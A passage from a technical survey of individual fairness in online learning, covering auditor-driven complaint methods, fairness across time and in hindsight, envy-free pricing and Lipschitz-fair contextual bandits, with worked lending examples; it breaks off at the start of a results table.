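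The 2018 paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence that people can act as the regulator. Later studies have tested parts of the idea. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to judge 200 criminal defendants from the records of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. Mahalanobis distances fitted to the jurors' risk ratings were better than plain distance at predicting which defendants would get similar ratings. This gives the parametric form some support, although the jurors were rating risk rather than reporting unfairness. They also disagreed about how a rating should affect bail. Of the defendants each considered extremely likely to reoffend, one juror would have granted bail to 76.5 per cent and at least one other to none.

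*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) comes closer to the regulator's task. Ten people judged whether pairs of COMPAS defendants were similar, with 500 pairs from each of two populations. Their agreement was 0.55 for one population and 0.51 for the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah fitted a Mahalanobis matrix to the majority's answers, but unlike the 2018 oracle's, the majority's answers need not all fit a single matrix. Olson and colleagues allow for mistaken answers to similarity questions, but tested their method on answers simulated from a random matrix, not on people's judgements.

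Shah also asked 60 other people what gap between the risk scores of two similar defendants they would accept. The median respondent had a 50% chance of accepting a gap of 0.039 in a panel of Black respondents and 0.063 in a panel of white respondents, though the difference between the panels may be due to chance. These gaps are in risk scores, not chances of selection, but if people are equally strict about selection, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 would roughly double the gap they accept.

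## Auditors who report unfair pairs without any metric

The 2018 method uses each complaint to infer a hidden matrix, so it works only if all the complaints are based on a single matrix. In 2020, Bechavod and colleagues proposed a method without the matrix. Their learner learns only which decision rules attract complaints and never estimates how similar two people are.

### One complaint per round

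In each round $k$ people apply, and the lender may approve any number of them. It chooses among *classifiers*, which are fixed rules for approving or rejecting applicants. A *policy* $\pi$ is a probability distribution over classifiers, and $\pi(x)$ is applicant $x$'s chance of approval. The lender makes an error when it approves someone who defaults or rejects someone who would have repaid. After each round it learns the correct decision for every applicant, including those it rejected. No real lender learns this much, and later work drops the assumption.

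An auditor looks at the applicants and their chances of approval, and searches for a pair with

$$|\pi(x) - \pi(x')| > d(x, x') + \alpha',$$

where $d$ is the auditor's own sense of distance and $\alpha'$ is a tolerance. If there are several such pairs, the auditor names any one of them. The distance only has to be non-negative and the same in both directions. The auditor may place A close to B and B close to C, yet A far from C, which no metric allows. The auditor may also have a change of mind, or hand over to somebody else, between rounds.

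This freedom makes the method robust to oversights. A missed violation could cause lasting errors in the 2018 algorithm. Here, it has the same effect as if the auditor had judged the two people less similar that day, which the model permits. The drawback is that the guarantees cover only what the auditor reports, whether or not the reports are correct.

Regret counts the lender's extra errors compared with the best fair policy. The best fair policy is the fixed policy with the fewest errors among those that stay within a slightly smaller tolerance, $\alpha = \alpha' - \varepsilon$, in every round. Such a policy always exists, because the lender could reject everyone.

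### Turning a complaint into extra loss

Bechavod and colleagues turn the complaints into data for an ordinary online learning algorithm that isn't designed for fairness. When the auditor reports that A had too high a chance compared with B, the lender adds made-up applicants to the round's data: $N$ copies of A who all default, and $N$ copies of B who all repay. A policy that gives A a higher chance than B makes more errors on these copies.

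Suppose three people, A, B and C, apply for loans. A and C would repay, and B would default. The auditor places A and B at distance 0.1 and reports gaps that exceed the distance by more than 0.2. The benchmark tolerance is 0.1, and $N$ is 40.

| Policy | Chances for A, B, C | Expected errors | Loss on the copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's | 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.9 | 60 | 60.9 |
| A fair alternative | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.2 | 48 | 49.2 |
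| Approve everyone | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 40 | 41.0 |

The lender's policy has a gap of 0.5 between A and B, so the auditor reports the pair. The 40 copies of A add 40 × 0.8 = 32 to the policy's loss, and the 40 copies of B add 40 × 0.7 = 28. The fair alternative makes 0.3 more errors on the real applicants, but its loss on the copies is 12 lower.

Approving everyone does even better in this round, because the loss on the copies keeps falling as the gap between A's and B's chances closes. That loss would fall further if B's chance overtook A's, but the auditor could then report the pair in the opposite order, and the new copies would push the policy back. In rounds without a complaint, only real errors count, which favours accurate policies over uniform ones.

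There must be enough copies to outweigh any gain in accuracy. In a round with a complaint, the lender's gap exceeds the distance by more than 0.2, while a benchmark policy's gap exceeds it by at most 0.1. The 40 copies therefore add at least 40 × 0.1 = 4 more to the lender's loss than to the benchmark's. With three applicants, the lender can make at most three fewer errors than the benchmark, so its total loss is at least 1 higher. In general, $N$ must be at least $(k+1)/\varepsilon$.

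### What the bounds promise

The simplest learner for the enlarged data is *exponential weights*, which keeps a weight for each classifier and shrinks it according to that classifier's losses. After the complaint above, a classifier that approves A and rejects B loses 80 on the copies, while one that treats them alike loses 40. With $|H|$ classifiers, both the regret and the number of rounds with a violation are at most about

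$$(N + k)\sqrt{T \ln |H|}.$$

With three applicants per round, 40 copies and 1,000 classifiers, this limits violations to about 113,000 of a million rounds and gives no guarantee before round 13,000. Gillen and colleagues could rely on a fixed matrix, and their bound grew only with the logarithm of $T$.

The new bound is much better for some families of rules that were hard to learn under the 2016 meritocratic definition. A form with 20 yes/no questions has $2^{20}$ possible lists of required features, and a learner that satisfies the 2016 definition may need on the order of $2^{20}$ rounds. The new bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of lists, which is about 14. The lender may act on a guess and correct it after a complaint, whereas the 2016 definition forbids favouring anyone on a guess.

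The limit on violations needs an extra assumption, which Bechavod and colleagues added in a revision after finding an error in their proof. The lender can change its policy every round, while the benchmark policy stays the same and must be fair in every round. The lender might therefore beat the benchmark in rounds without complaints. If it made one fewer error in each of 500,000 such rounds, this could offset the losses from as many rounds with complaints and keep its total regret small. Bechavod and colleagues assume that the lender does no better than the benchmark in rounds without complaints. They find this plausible when the auditor's standard fits well with accurate prediction, or when every round brings a similar mix of people, but neither condition has to hold if an adversary picks the applicants.

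### People the auditor never saw

If applicants are independent draws from one population, the lender can eventually stop consulting the auditor and apply the average of all the policies it has used to new people. Under the same assumption about quiet rounds, Bechavod and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average policy's treatment of two people differs by at most $d(x,x') + \alpha' + \lambda$ for all but a fraction $\lambda$ of pairs, where $\lambda$ shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$.

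Averaging policies can spread unfairness across more pairs, and the proof has to account for this. Suppose the auditor regards A and B as identical, and B and C as identical, but A and C as completely different. One policy approves only A, which is unfair to B. Another approves A and B, which is unfair to C. Their average approves A, B and C with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0, which is unfair to both B and C, though by less.

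However, the average can exceed the permitted gap by a further $\lambda$ only if at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the policies were unfair to that pair. Because violations are limited, most policies were unfair to few pairs, so few pairs can have been treated unfairly by that large a fraction of the policies.

In the example with 1,000 classifiers, the formula gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.34 after a million rounds, which is too large to be much use, and about 0.11 after a hundred million. Accuracy converges faster. After a million rounds, the average policy's error rate is within about 4 percentage points of the best fair policy's.

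### When rejected applicants' outcomes stay hidden

In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2022) assume that the lender sees outcomes only for the people it approves. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner always sees the result of its own choice. Here, the lender learns the loss from both approving and rejecting a person if it approves them, but if it rejects them, it can't tell whether the rejection was an error.

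They replace the true loss with one that the lender can always compute:

| | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Rejected, would repay | Rejected, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Substitute loss | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the true loss, approval is better than rejection by 1 for someone who would repay and worse by 1 for someone who would default. The substitute loss halves both differences. It therefore also halves the difference in loss between any two policies, so a policy with low regret under the substitute loss also has low regret under the true one.

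The result is a *semi-bandit* problem, in which the learner picks several options at once and sees the loss of each option it picked. The options here are approving or rejecting each applicant, including the made-up copies. The learner must still estimate the losses its other policies would have incurred. A standard method divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it. If the lender approves someone with probability 0.1 and that person defaults, it counts ten defaults, and if it rejects the person, it counts none, so the estimate is right on average.

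Bechavod and Roth also avoid the assumption about quiet rounds, by letting the number of copies $N$ grow with the length of the run. The lender can make at most $kT$ fewer errors than the benchmark, and each round with a complaint adds at least $N\varepsilon$ to the loss on the copies. Fewer errors can therefore offset at most $kT/(N\varepsilon)$ such rounds. More copies lower this bound but make the losses larger and harder to learn from, with regret of order $N^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$. Setting $N = T^{1/5}$ makes both the bound and the regret grow like $T^{4/5}$.

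### Panels that disagree

Few applicants would accept a single auditor's sense of fairness as the standard, so Bechavod and Roth use a panel of $m$ auditors and count a pair as unfairly treated if at least a fraction $\gamma$ of them object. One objection is enough when $\gamma = 1/m$, while $\gamma = 1$ requires the panel to be unanimous. The auditors' task is the same for any $\gamma$, so a lender can use one set of answers to compare different values.

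Suppose five auditors place A and B at distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. As the gap between A's and B's chances widens, the auditors object one by one, starting with the strictest. If three objections are needed, the panel objects exactly when the third auditor does, so on this pair it behaves like a single auditor with a distance of 0.20, whatever policy the lender uses. A different auditor may be decisive on another pair, because the order of strictness can change from pair to pair.

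Even if each auditor's distances form a metric, the panel's combined distances may not. Suppose one auditor regards A and B as identical and C as completely different from both. A second regards B and C as identical and A as completely different from both. A third regards all three as identical. By majority vote, A is identical to B and B is identical to C, but A is completely different from C, so a method that required a metric could not learn from this panel.

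*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) extends the argument to any *monotone* rule for combining objections. Under such a rule, an additional objection can never turn a verdict of "unfair" into "fair". Here are four monotone rules applied to the five auditors above.

| The panel objects if | Equivalent single distance for A and B |
|---|---|
| Any auditor objects | 0.05 |
| The second auditor objects, or any four do | 0.10 |
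| Any three object | 0.20 |
| All five object | 0.60 |

The rule in the second row gives one member special authority, which a simple threshold cannot do. The panel and its rule may also change every round. With five auditors there are 32 conceivable patterns of objection, but only six can occur on a given pair, because the auditors always start objecting in the same order as the gap widens. Under a monotone rule, the verdict therefore changes at most once. A non-monotone rule can give absurd results. If a panel objected only when exactly one member did, then with no tolerance a gap of 0.08 between A and B would be unfair but a gap of 0.15 would be fair.

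Auditing on a panel takes more work than auditing alone. If every member names only one pair, five people who all object to the treatment of A and B might each name a different pair, and the panel would miss the one they agree on. Bechavod notes that auditors on a panel generally have to list all their objections, except for members who can object alone. This brings back much of the burden that the 2020 paper had removed.

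### Algorithms that can run on large families of rules

Exponential weights needs a weight for every classifier, and a form with 40 yes/no questions gives about a trillion classifiers, one for each list of required features. An *oracle-efficient* algorithm avoids storing the weights by calling a routine, the oracle, that returns the classifier with the fewest errors on a given set of labelled examples. The algorithm must run in polynomial time if each call counts as one step. The oracle itself can be slow, so oracle-efficiency shows only that learning online is not much harder than fitting a classifier to a fixed data set.

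The oracle-efficient algorithms in these papers add random made-up examples to the record and ask the oracle for the best classifier. Each call returns one classifier, drawn at random from a policy that the lender never writes down. This is a problem because the auditor has to judge the policy's approval probabilities, not single decisions. For example, a policy that tosses a coin between approving only A and approving only B is perfectly fair to the two, but every classifier it draws looks as unfair as possible.

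The lender therefore draws many classifiers and shows the auditor the average. The 2020 method makes $T$ calls to the oracle per round for this purpose. Bechavod reduces the number to about

$$\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2kT}{\delta}.$$

With three applicants, a million rounds, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 119,000 calls instead of a million. The auditors use a slightly stricter tolerance to allow for sampling error, so they still catch any pair whose true chances are too far apart.

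Bechavod also replaces the fixed number of copies with a weight on unfairness that changes during the run. The weight rises after complaints and slowly decays when there are none. A lender with lenient auditors therefore avoids the large losses that strict auditors would require, and the limit on violations again holds without any assumption about quiet rounds.

The table compares the three papers, leaving out constants and every factor except $T$. All three measure regret against a fixed policy that is fair in every round.

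| Paper | Outcomes seen | Source of complaints | Algorithm | Regret | Rounds with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bechavod and colleagues | Everyone's | One auditor | Exponential weights | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$, with the assumption about quiet rounds |
| Bechavod and colleagues | Everyone's | One auditor | Oracle-efficient | $T^{7/9}$ | $T^{7/9}$ |
| Bechavod and Roth | Approved people's | Panel with a threshold | Exp2, a form of exponential weights | $T^{4/5}$ | $T^{4/5}$ |
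| Bechavod and Roth | Approved people's | Panel with a threshold | Oracle-efficient | $T^{41/45}$ | $T^{41/45}$ |
| Bechavod | Everyone's | Panel with any monotone rule | Oracle-efficient | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Bechavod | Approved people's | Panel with any monotone rule | Oracle-efficient | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ |

The second row shows the rates Bechavod gives for the 2020 algorithm. The revised 2020 paper states $T^{1/2}$ for its oracle-efficient version, again under the assumption about quiet rounds.

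Over a million rounds, $T^{41/45}$ is about 293,000 and $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000, so the 2024 algorithm cuts the order of violations by about two thirds when the lender sees only approved people's outcomes. A designer can reduce violations further at the expense of accuracy. When everyone's outcomes are visible, the possible rates are

$$\text{regret } T^{1/2 + 2b}, \quad \text{violations } T^{3/4 - b}, \quad 0 \le b \le 1/4.$$

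Over a million rounds, the bounds at $b = 0$ are 1,000 for regret and about 31,600 for violations, and at $b = 1/12$ both are 10,000. At $b = 1/4$ the bound on violations falls to 1,000, but the regret bound grows in proportion to $T$ and so guarantees nothing. With one-sided feedback, the bounds grow as $T^{2/3+2b}$ for regret and $T^{5/6-b}$ for violations, for $b$ up to 1/6. Nobody has shown that this trade-off is the best possible, and Bechavod leaves open how many violations a lender with low regret must commit.

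The factors missing from the table greatly affect the guarantees. The oracle-efficient algorithms need a *separating set*, a small collection of made-up people such that any two classifiers disagree on at least one of them. For lists of required features, one person per feature, lacking only that feature, is enough, so 20 features need 20 people. With this set, three applicants per round and a tolerance of 0.1, Bechavod's bound on violations guarantees nothing until after $10^{15}$ rounds. The corresponding bound for exponential weights takes effect after about 26,000 rounds, and a computer can easily store the million weights the algorithm requires. For a family of this size, exponential weights is inefficient but has by far the better guarantee, provided the assumption about quiet rounds holds.

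### Can people do the auditor's job?

People sometimes recognise unfairness in a particular case without stating a general rule. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the tennis player James Blake. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams in the 2018 US Open final, Blake wrote that he had said worse to umpires and gone unpunished.

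Their framework lets people say that two individuals deserve the same treatment, or that one deserves treatment at least as good as the other's. A symmetric distance cannot express the second judgment. In their experiment, they showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked only whether the two should receive equal treatment. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether the person reoffended, and they had no guidance on what fairness meant.

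The researchers then trained a classifier to predict reoffending under each student's constraints. Without constraints, its error rate was about 32 per cent. With a permitted gap of 0.3 between paired defendants, error rates differed by up to nearly 8 percentage points among students who had each imposed about 16 constraints. The correlation between the number of constraints and the error rate was only 0.69, so which pairs a student chose also mattered. For some students, a small loss of accuracy removed most of the unfairness, while for others every reduction in unfairness required a large loss.

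The theorems still hold when auditors disagree in this way, since they allow the auditors' distances to be inconsistent, but the disagreement can make the benchmark worthless. When Jung and colleagues imposed all 1,432 of the students' constraints together, the classifier could do no better than a mixture of its most accurate predictions and random guesses. If a lender treated a pair as unfair whenever one panel member objected, it could then have low regret just because the best fair policy was so poor. About a quarter of the constraints accounted for all of the conflict with accuracy, which suggests that requiring several objections might help. The study can't show how much, because each student judged a random selection of pairs.

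Shah asked ten annotators whether two defendants were so comparable that very different risk scores would be unfair, which is close to the question an auditor answers. The profile cards left out race, but a heading named the population. Both defendants in every pair came from the same population, so the annotators never had to compare a Black defendant with a white one.

Comparing people from different groups may be the hardest judgement for an auditor. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, considered it "virtually impossible" for a human judge to make this comparison fairly with the COMPAS data, so they simulated the judgements by ranking defendants within each group and treating defendants with similar ranks in different groups as similar. This gives usable answers but assumes in advance how the two groups compare.

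The people in these experiments judged fixed records, whereas an auditor also has to compare each applicant's chance of approval with everyone else's, and do so again whenever the policy changes. Most participants also made few judgements. The students judged 50 pairs each, but even the most favourable bounds above become meaningful only after more than 10,000 rounds of auditing.

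## Comparing people who arrive at different times

The rules so far compare only people who apply in the same round. A learner that improves will eventually treat an applicant differently from a similar person who applied last year, and that is not unfair under any of these rules. If a bank decides on each application as it comes in, every round contains only one person, so there is no one to compare that applicant with.

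Gillen and colleagues applied their fairness constraint only within each round, partly so that early, uninformed choices would not restrict later ones. They also note that if the constraint applied between rounds, no algorithm could guarantee that both regret and the number of violations grow more slowly than $T$. Suppose a lender gives one type of applicant a 50 per cent chance of a loan for 100 rounds and then learns that the best fair chance is 90 per cent. If it switches to 90 per cent, it treats every later applicant of that type differently from the first 100, and violations grow in proportion to $T$. Staying at 50 per cent avoids those violations but makes regret grow in proportion to $T$.

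Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, argue that people make comparisons across time. Courts follow precedent in similar cases. Customers compare a price with earlier prices and resent increases that costs do not justify. Politicians defend their conduct by pointing to a rival who did the same and went unpunished. Gupta and Kamble also reject the compromise of treating time as one more feature, so that two otherwise identical people count as less alike the further apart they arrive. They reject it because a lender could then favour a member of one group today and turn away a similar member of another group later, with the date as its only justification.

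### Two rules that bind across time

In their model, one person arrives per round, and the learner makes a decision $x_t$ between 0 and 1. Higher decisions are better for the person. The decision could be the size of a loan, as a share of the largest loan on offer, or the chance of getting one. People come in a finite number of types, $c_t$ is the type that arrives in round $t$, and everyone knows the metric $d$. *Fairness across time* requires, for every pair of rounds $s$ and $t$,

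$$|x_t - x_s| \le K\, d(c_t, c_s),$$

where $K$ is a constant. *Fairness in hindsight* only sets a lower limit, and only in comparison with the past:

$$x_t \ge x_s - K\, d(c_t, c_s) \quad \text{whenever } s \le t.$$

The table applies both rules to four loans, with $K = 1$, and compares each loan with the earlier ones.

| Year | Applicant | Loan | Fair across time | Fair in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
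| 2023 | A | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | B, identical to A | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| 2025 | C, at distance 0.2 from A and B | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 | D, identical to A and B | 0.40 | No | No |

D has a complaint under either rule, because B got more. A has a complaint only under fairness across time, because fairness in hindsight compares a decision only with earlier ones, and nobody similar had received a larger loan when A applied. Gupta and Kamble compare this to courts, which apply a new ruling to later cases but seldom reopen old ones. Under fairness in hindsight, decisions for people of the same type can rise over time but never fall.

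A lender that knows everything about its applicants gains almost nothing from the weaker definition. It could use the best Lipschitz rule in every round, which satisfies both definitions. Gupta and Kamble prove that no policy that is fair in hindsight can beat that rule by more than a constant over the whole run, because each type's loan can rise from 0 to 1 only once. The choice of definition matters more when the lender has to learn.

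### Why binding in both directions prevents learning

Gupta and Kamble give the example of a bank that enters a new market, sees only each applicant's age, and does not know whether younger people are better or worse risks. The first applicant is 18. Under fairness across time, the bank must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount it lends this person.

Suppose that a loan of size $x$ to an 18-year-old earns the bank $x$ on average if the young are good risks and loses $x$ on average if they are bad risks. After a first loan of 0.5, the bank does 0.5 worse on every later 18-year-old than it would with the right decision, in either case. A larger or smaller first loan narrows this gap in one case and widens it in the other. Regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$.

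The general result requires only that two possible models of the applicants have different best fair rules. It also holds if $K$ grows with the time between two decisions, because two people of the same type are at distance 0, and $K$ times 0 is 0 however large $K$ is.

### Starting low and raising later

Fairness in hindsight leaves room to learn, provided the learner starts low. Cautious Fair Exploration, or CaFE, is Gupta and Kamble's algorithm for doing this. It needs a finite list of models of how decisions and types affect the learner's gains, one of which must be true, and it has two phases:

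1. *Explore.* Give everyone the same small decision $\varepsilon$, and after each outcome compute how probable each model makes the record. Stop once some model has, against each of its rivals, been ahead by a factor of $T$.
2. *Exploit.* Treat that model as true, and use the best Lipschitz rule among those that give everyone at least $\varepsilon$.

All decisions in the first phase are equal, so nobody has grounds for complaint during it. Decisions in the second phase are never below $\varepsilon$, so they are fair compared with those in the first, and the Lipschitz rule keeps them fair compared with each other.

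Suppose there is one type of applicant and 10,000 rounds. A loan of size $x$ either earns $x$ or loses $x$. It earns with probability 0.75 under the optimistic model and 0.25 under the pessimistic model, so each success triples the odds of the optimistic model and each failure divides them by three. Since $3^9$ is 19,683 and $3^8$ is only 6,561, the bank needs nine more successes than failures, or the reverse, to settle on a model. This takes about 18 rounds on average. The bank can set $\varepsilon$ as low as 0.0001. If the optimistic model is true, the bank forgoes about 0.5 per round while it explores, or 9 in total, and then makes full loans. If the pessimistic model is true, it keeps making tiny loans and loses about 0.5 over the whole run. The chance of settling on the wrong model is below 1 in 10,000, and regret grows like $\ln T$.

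This works because in the example a tiny loan reveals as much as a large one. Real borrowers may nearly all repay a tiny loan, whatever their type. Gupta and Kamble describe the problem by an exponent $M$: the information in one outcome shrinks like $\varepsilon^M$ as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ is then of order $T^{-1/(M+1)}$, and regret is at most of order

$$T^{\frac{M}{M+1}} \ln T.$$

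If the bank's decision is a probability of approval, for instance, it learns only from the applicants it approves. At a probability of 1 per cent, it gets one informative outcome per hundred applicants, so $M = 1$, and regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

With $M = 2$ the trade-off becomes severe. In the problem Gupta and Kamble use for their lower bound, the learner gains or loses 1 each round, and the decision $x$ affects only the chance of each. The chance of a gain is $(1+x)/2$ if generosity raises it and $(1-x)/2$ if generosity lowers it. At a decision of 0.05, the learner has to tell a 52.5 per cent chance from a 47.5 per cent one. These are approximate figures for 10,000 rounds.

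| Starting decision $\varepsilon$ | Average length of exploration | Regret if generosity pays | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,840 rounds | 1,750 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 460 rounds | 410 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 110 rounds | 90 | 2,000 |

A learner that was free to lower its decisions could choose $x = 1$ once. The outcome would be a guaranteed gain under one model and a guaranteed loss under the other, so the learner would know which model was true after one round, with a total regret of at most 1. Under fairness in hindsight, the learner would then have to choose $x = 1$ in every later round.

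Gupta and Kamble prove that the power of $T$ in CaFE's bound is the best possible on such problems. An algorithm that raises its decisions on weak evidence may well be wrong, and it cannot lower them again. Strong evidence takes a long time to gather because low decisions reveal little.

The learner must also know $T$ in advance. Bandit algorithms usually avoid this requirement by planning for a short run and restarting with a longer plan each time the old one ends. But under a short plan, the learner would raise decisions on evidence good enough for a short run, and it could not lower them again under the longer plan.

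### Who pays for the caution

Under fairness in hindsight, the people who arrive first get the cautious decisions an algorithm makes while it is learning. Gupta and Kamble acknowledge that people might wait until this phase ends, though they expect that few borrowers can wait long. They also raise the more troubling possibility that the first applicants to a new loan programme will be those in the most desperate need. If such need is more common in some groups, those groups will get more of the small early loans. An algorithm can therefore be fair in hindsight to every individual and still leave one group worse off.

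The rule also assumes that the metric and the learner's gains stay the same over time, and Gupta and Kamble say that their results do not apply otherwise. Under the rule, a bank that had raised its loans in good years could not reduce them in a recession, however many borrowers had begun to default. An earlier proposal by Heidari and Krause, which Gupta and Kamble discuss, avoids this problem by comparing only people who arrive within a fixed number of rounds of each other. Gupta and Kamble count it as an advantage of their own rule that it does not require anyone to choose such a number.

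### Raising decisions without overshooting

CaFE picks from a finite list of models. A shop that is looking for its most profitable price faces a continuous curve, and there the difficulty is to stop in time. Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, study this case under a rule they call *envy-freeness*. Its recipients are customer segments, or groups of employees, each of which gets one decision per round. With $x_{i,t}$ for segment $i$'s decision in round $t$, the rule is

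$$x_{i,t} \ge x_{j,s} - s(i,j) \quad \text{whenever } s \le t,$$

where the slack $s(i,j)$ says how far $i$ may fall behind $j$. The slack between a segment and itself is 0, so each segment's decisions can only improve. Unlike a distance, the slack can differ by direction. A shop might promise that students never pay more than other adults, and that other adults never pay more than $5 above the student price. With salaries, equal pay with zero slack would mean that women's average pay in 2022 had to match or exceed men's in 2020, but men's pay in 2020 would not have to match women's in 2022.

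Suppose the decision is a discount, so customers prefer a higher one. If the best discount is 10 dollars and the shop tries 12, it has to offer at least 12 from then on. Salem and colleagues address this by measuring the slope of the curve with two nearby discounts and taking the next step from the lower one.

Suppose profit falls short of its peak by $(x-10)^2$ at a discount of $x$ dollars, and the shop knows only that the slope changes by at most 2 for each extra dollar. It tries discounts of 4 and 5 dollars and finds that profit rises by 11. The usual rule is to divide this slope by 2 and raise the discount by the result, 5.50 dollars. That step overshoots the peak if the shop starts from 5 dollars, since it leads to 10.50, but is safe from 4 dollars, where it leads to 9.50. The true slope at 4 is 12, so the peak must be at least 6 dollars away, and the slope measured between 4 and 5 can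 only understate the slope at 4.

The next two trials, at 8.50 and 9.50, give a rise of 2 and a step of 1 dollar, which only takes the shop from 8.50 back to 9.50. To get closer, the shop must test discounts that lie closer together. When sales are noisy, measuring the slope accurately enough across a gap of $\delta$ takes on the order of $1/\delta^4$ sales. The algorithm therefore narrows the gap only as the curve flattens, when the shop is already near the peak and each further trial costs it little.

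For one or two segments, Salem and colleagues obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, the same as without a fairness rule. With more segments, their simpler algorithm has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and they conjecture that $\sqrt{T}$ is possible. These rates depend on knowing how curved the profit function is. They cite parallel work in which the learner knows only that the profit function has a single peak and no sudden jumps. In that setting, requiring that decisions never decrease raises the best possible regret from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $T^{3/4}$.

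Either way, the learner loses far less than in the example with $M = 2$. On a smooth curve with known curvature, it can determine the direction of the peak from any point and approach it in small steps. In Gupta and Kamble's hard case, by contrast, low decisions give almost no information about high ones.

### Fairness to everyone who might apply today

Xue and colleagues leave the past alone and extend the comparison to people who could have applied today but didn't. One person arrives per round, with a context $x$ made up of $d$ features, each between 0 and 1. The learner chooses between two arms, such as approving and rejecting. Its policy for the round, $p_t(x)$, gives the chance of arm 1 for every possible context, and must satisfy

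$$|p_t(x) - p_t(x')| \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

A smaller $L$ makes the rule stricter. The rule covers the whole space of contexts, so it constrains decisions even though only one person is present.

Take a single feature, a credit score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that approving someone with score $x$ gains $x - 0.5$ on average, while rejecting gains nothing. A lender that knew this and had no fairness rule would approve everyone above 0.5, and would earn 1/8 per applicant more than by rejecting everybody. With $L = 2$, the chance of approval needs a stretch of 0.5 to rise from 0 to 1. The best fair policy places it symmetrically around the break-even score:

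$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \quad \text{for } 0.25 \le x \le 0.75,$$

with a chance of 0 below that range and 1 above it.

| Score | Gain from approval | Chance without the rule | Best fair chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | either | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
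| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding up the loss over all scores gives

$$2\int_0^{1/4} u\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - 2u\right) du = \frac{1}{96},$$

where $u$ is the distance from the break-even score. That is a twelfth of the 1/8 that perfect selection earns.

For any $L$ above 1, the loss in this example is $1/(24L^2)$, so doubling $L$ cuts it to a quarter. Xue and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks like $1/L^2$ in general, once $L$ is large enough. The policy randomises only within a distance of $1/L$ from the boundary where the two arms are equally good. The share of people in that strip is only of order $1/L$, and each of them loses at most an amount of order $1/L$ by getting the wrong arm.

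### Why the lender must learn who applies

Without the fairness rule, a lender would need to know only the gain from approving each person, but under the rule it also needs to know how people are distributed around the boundary.

Keep the same gains and $L = 2$, but suppose that four fifths of applicants score above 0.5, spread evenly within each half. The chance of approval exactly at 0.5 makes no difference to the lender's earnings there, but it limits the chances on both sides. If that chance is $q$, the total loss is

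$$\frac{1.6\,(1-q)^3 + 0.4\,q^3}{24},$$

where 1.6 and 0.4 are the densities of applicants above and below the boundary. The loss is smallest at $q = 2/3$. The lender should shift the ramp to the left, accepting more bad loans to the few people below the boundary in order to reject fewer of the many above it.

With one feature, $q$ is a single number. With $d$ features the boundary is a surface of $d - 1$ dimensions, and the mix of people on its two sides can vary from place to place. The lender then has to learn a whole function along that surface, even though rewards are linear. After $n$ applicants, its error in judging such functions is of order $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ when $d$ is at least 4. Summing over $T$ rounds gives a regret, compared with the best fair policy, of order

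$$\sqrt{T} + T^{\frac{d-2}{d-1}}$$

up to logarithms, where the second term appears only for $d \ge 4$. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, while the second term is 10,000 for four features and about 215,000 for ten. Xue and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for one common distance, the sum of the differences in each feature. Their proof fixes the gains and varies only the density of people near the boundary, which confirms that the extra regret comes from not knowing who applies.

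Their main algorithm begins by tossing a fair coin for every applicant, which is trivially fair because everyone gets the same chances. It then estimates the rewards, solves a linear program to find the best Lipschitz assignment of chances to the people seen so far, and extends those chances to every possible context. It repeats the estimation and assignment each time the number of rounds doubles. When contexts vary continuously, it needs no further exploration, because the ramp sends some people near the boundary to each arm. The fairness constraint therefore helps the algorithm gather information, whereas the equal lotteries under the 2016 rule delay the use of information. If contexts are discrete, there may be nobody on the ramp, so Xue and colleagues use an optimistic, UCB-style algorithm instead.

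### Simulations and two data sets

Xue and colleagues ran simulations with one to four features and between 1,024 and 32,768 rounds. In most of them, regret grew roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, even with four features, where the worst-case rate is $T^{2/3}$. They suspect the designs were too easy because their symmetry made the best chance one half everywhere along the boundary, which left no function to learn. When they made the mix of people vary along the boundary, regret grew like $T^{0.65}$, close to the predicted exponent.

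They also tested the algorithm on 43,303 census records, where it predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, and on 73,462 records of job applicants, where it predicted employment. The reward was 1 for a correct prediction. The table shows average accuracy over 32,768 rounds, including the initial coin tosses, in 50 runs.

| Data | $L = 0.25$ | $L = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
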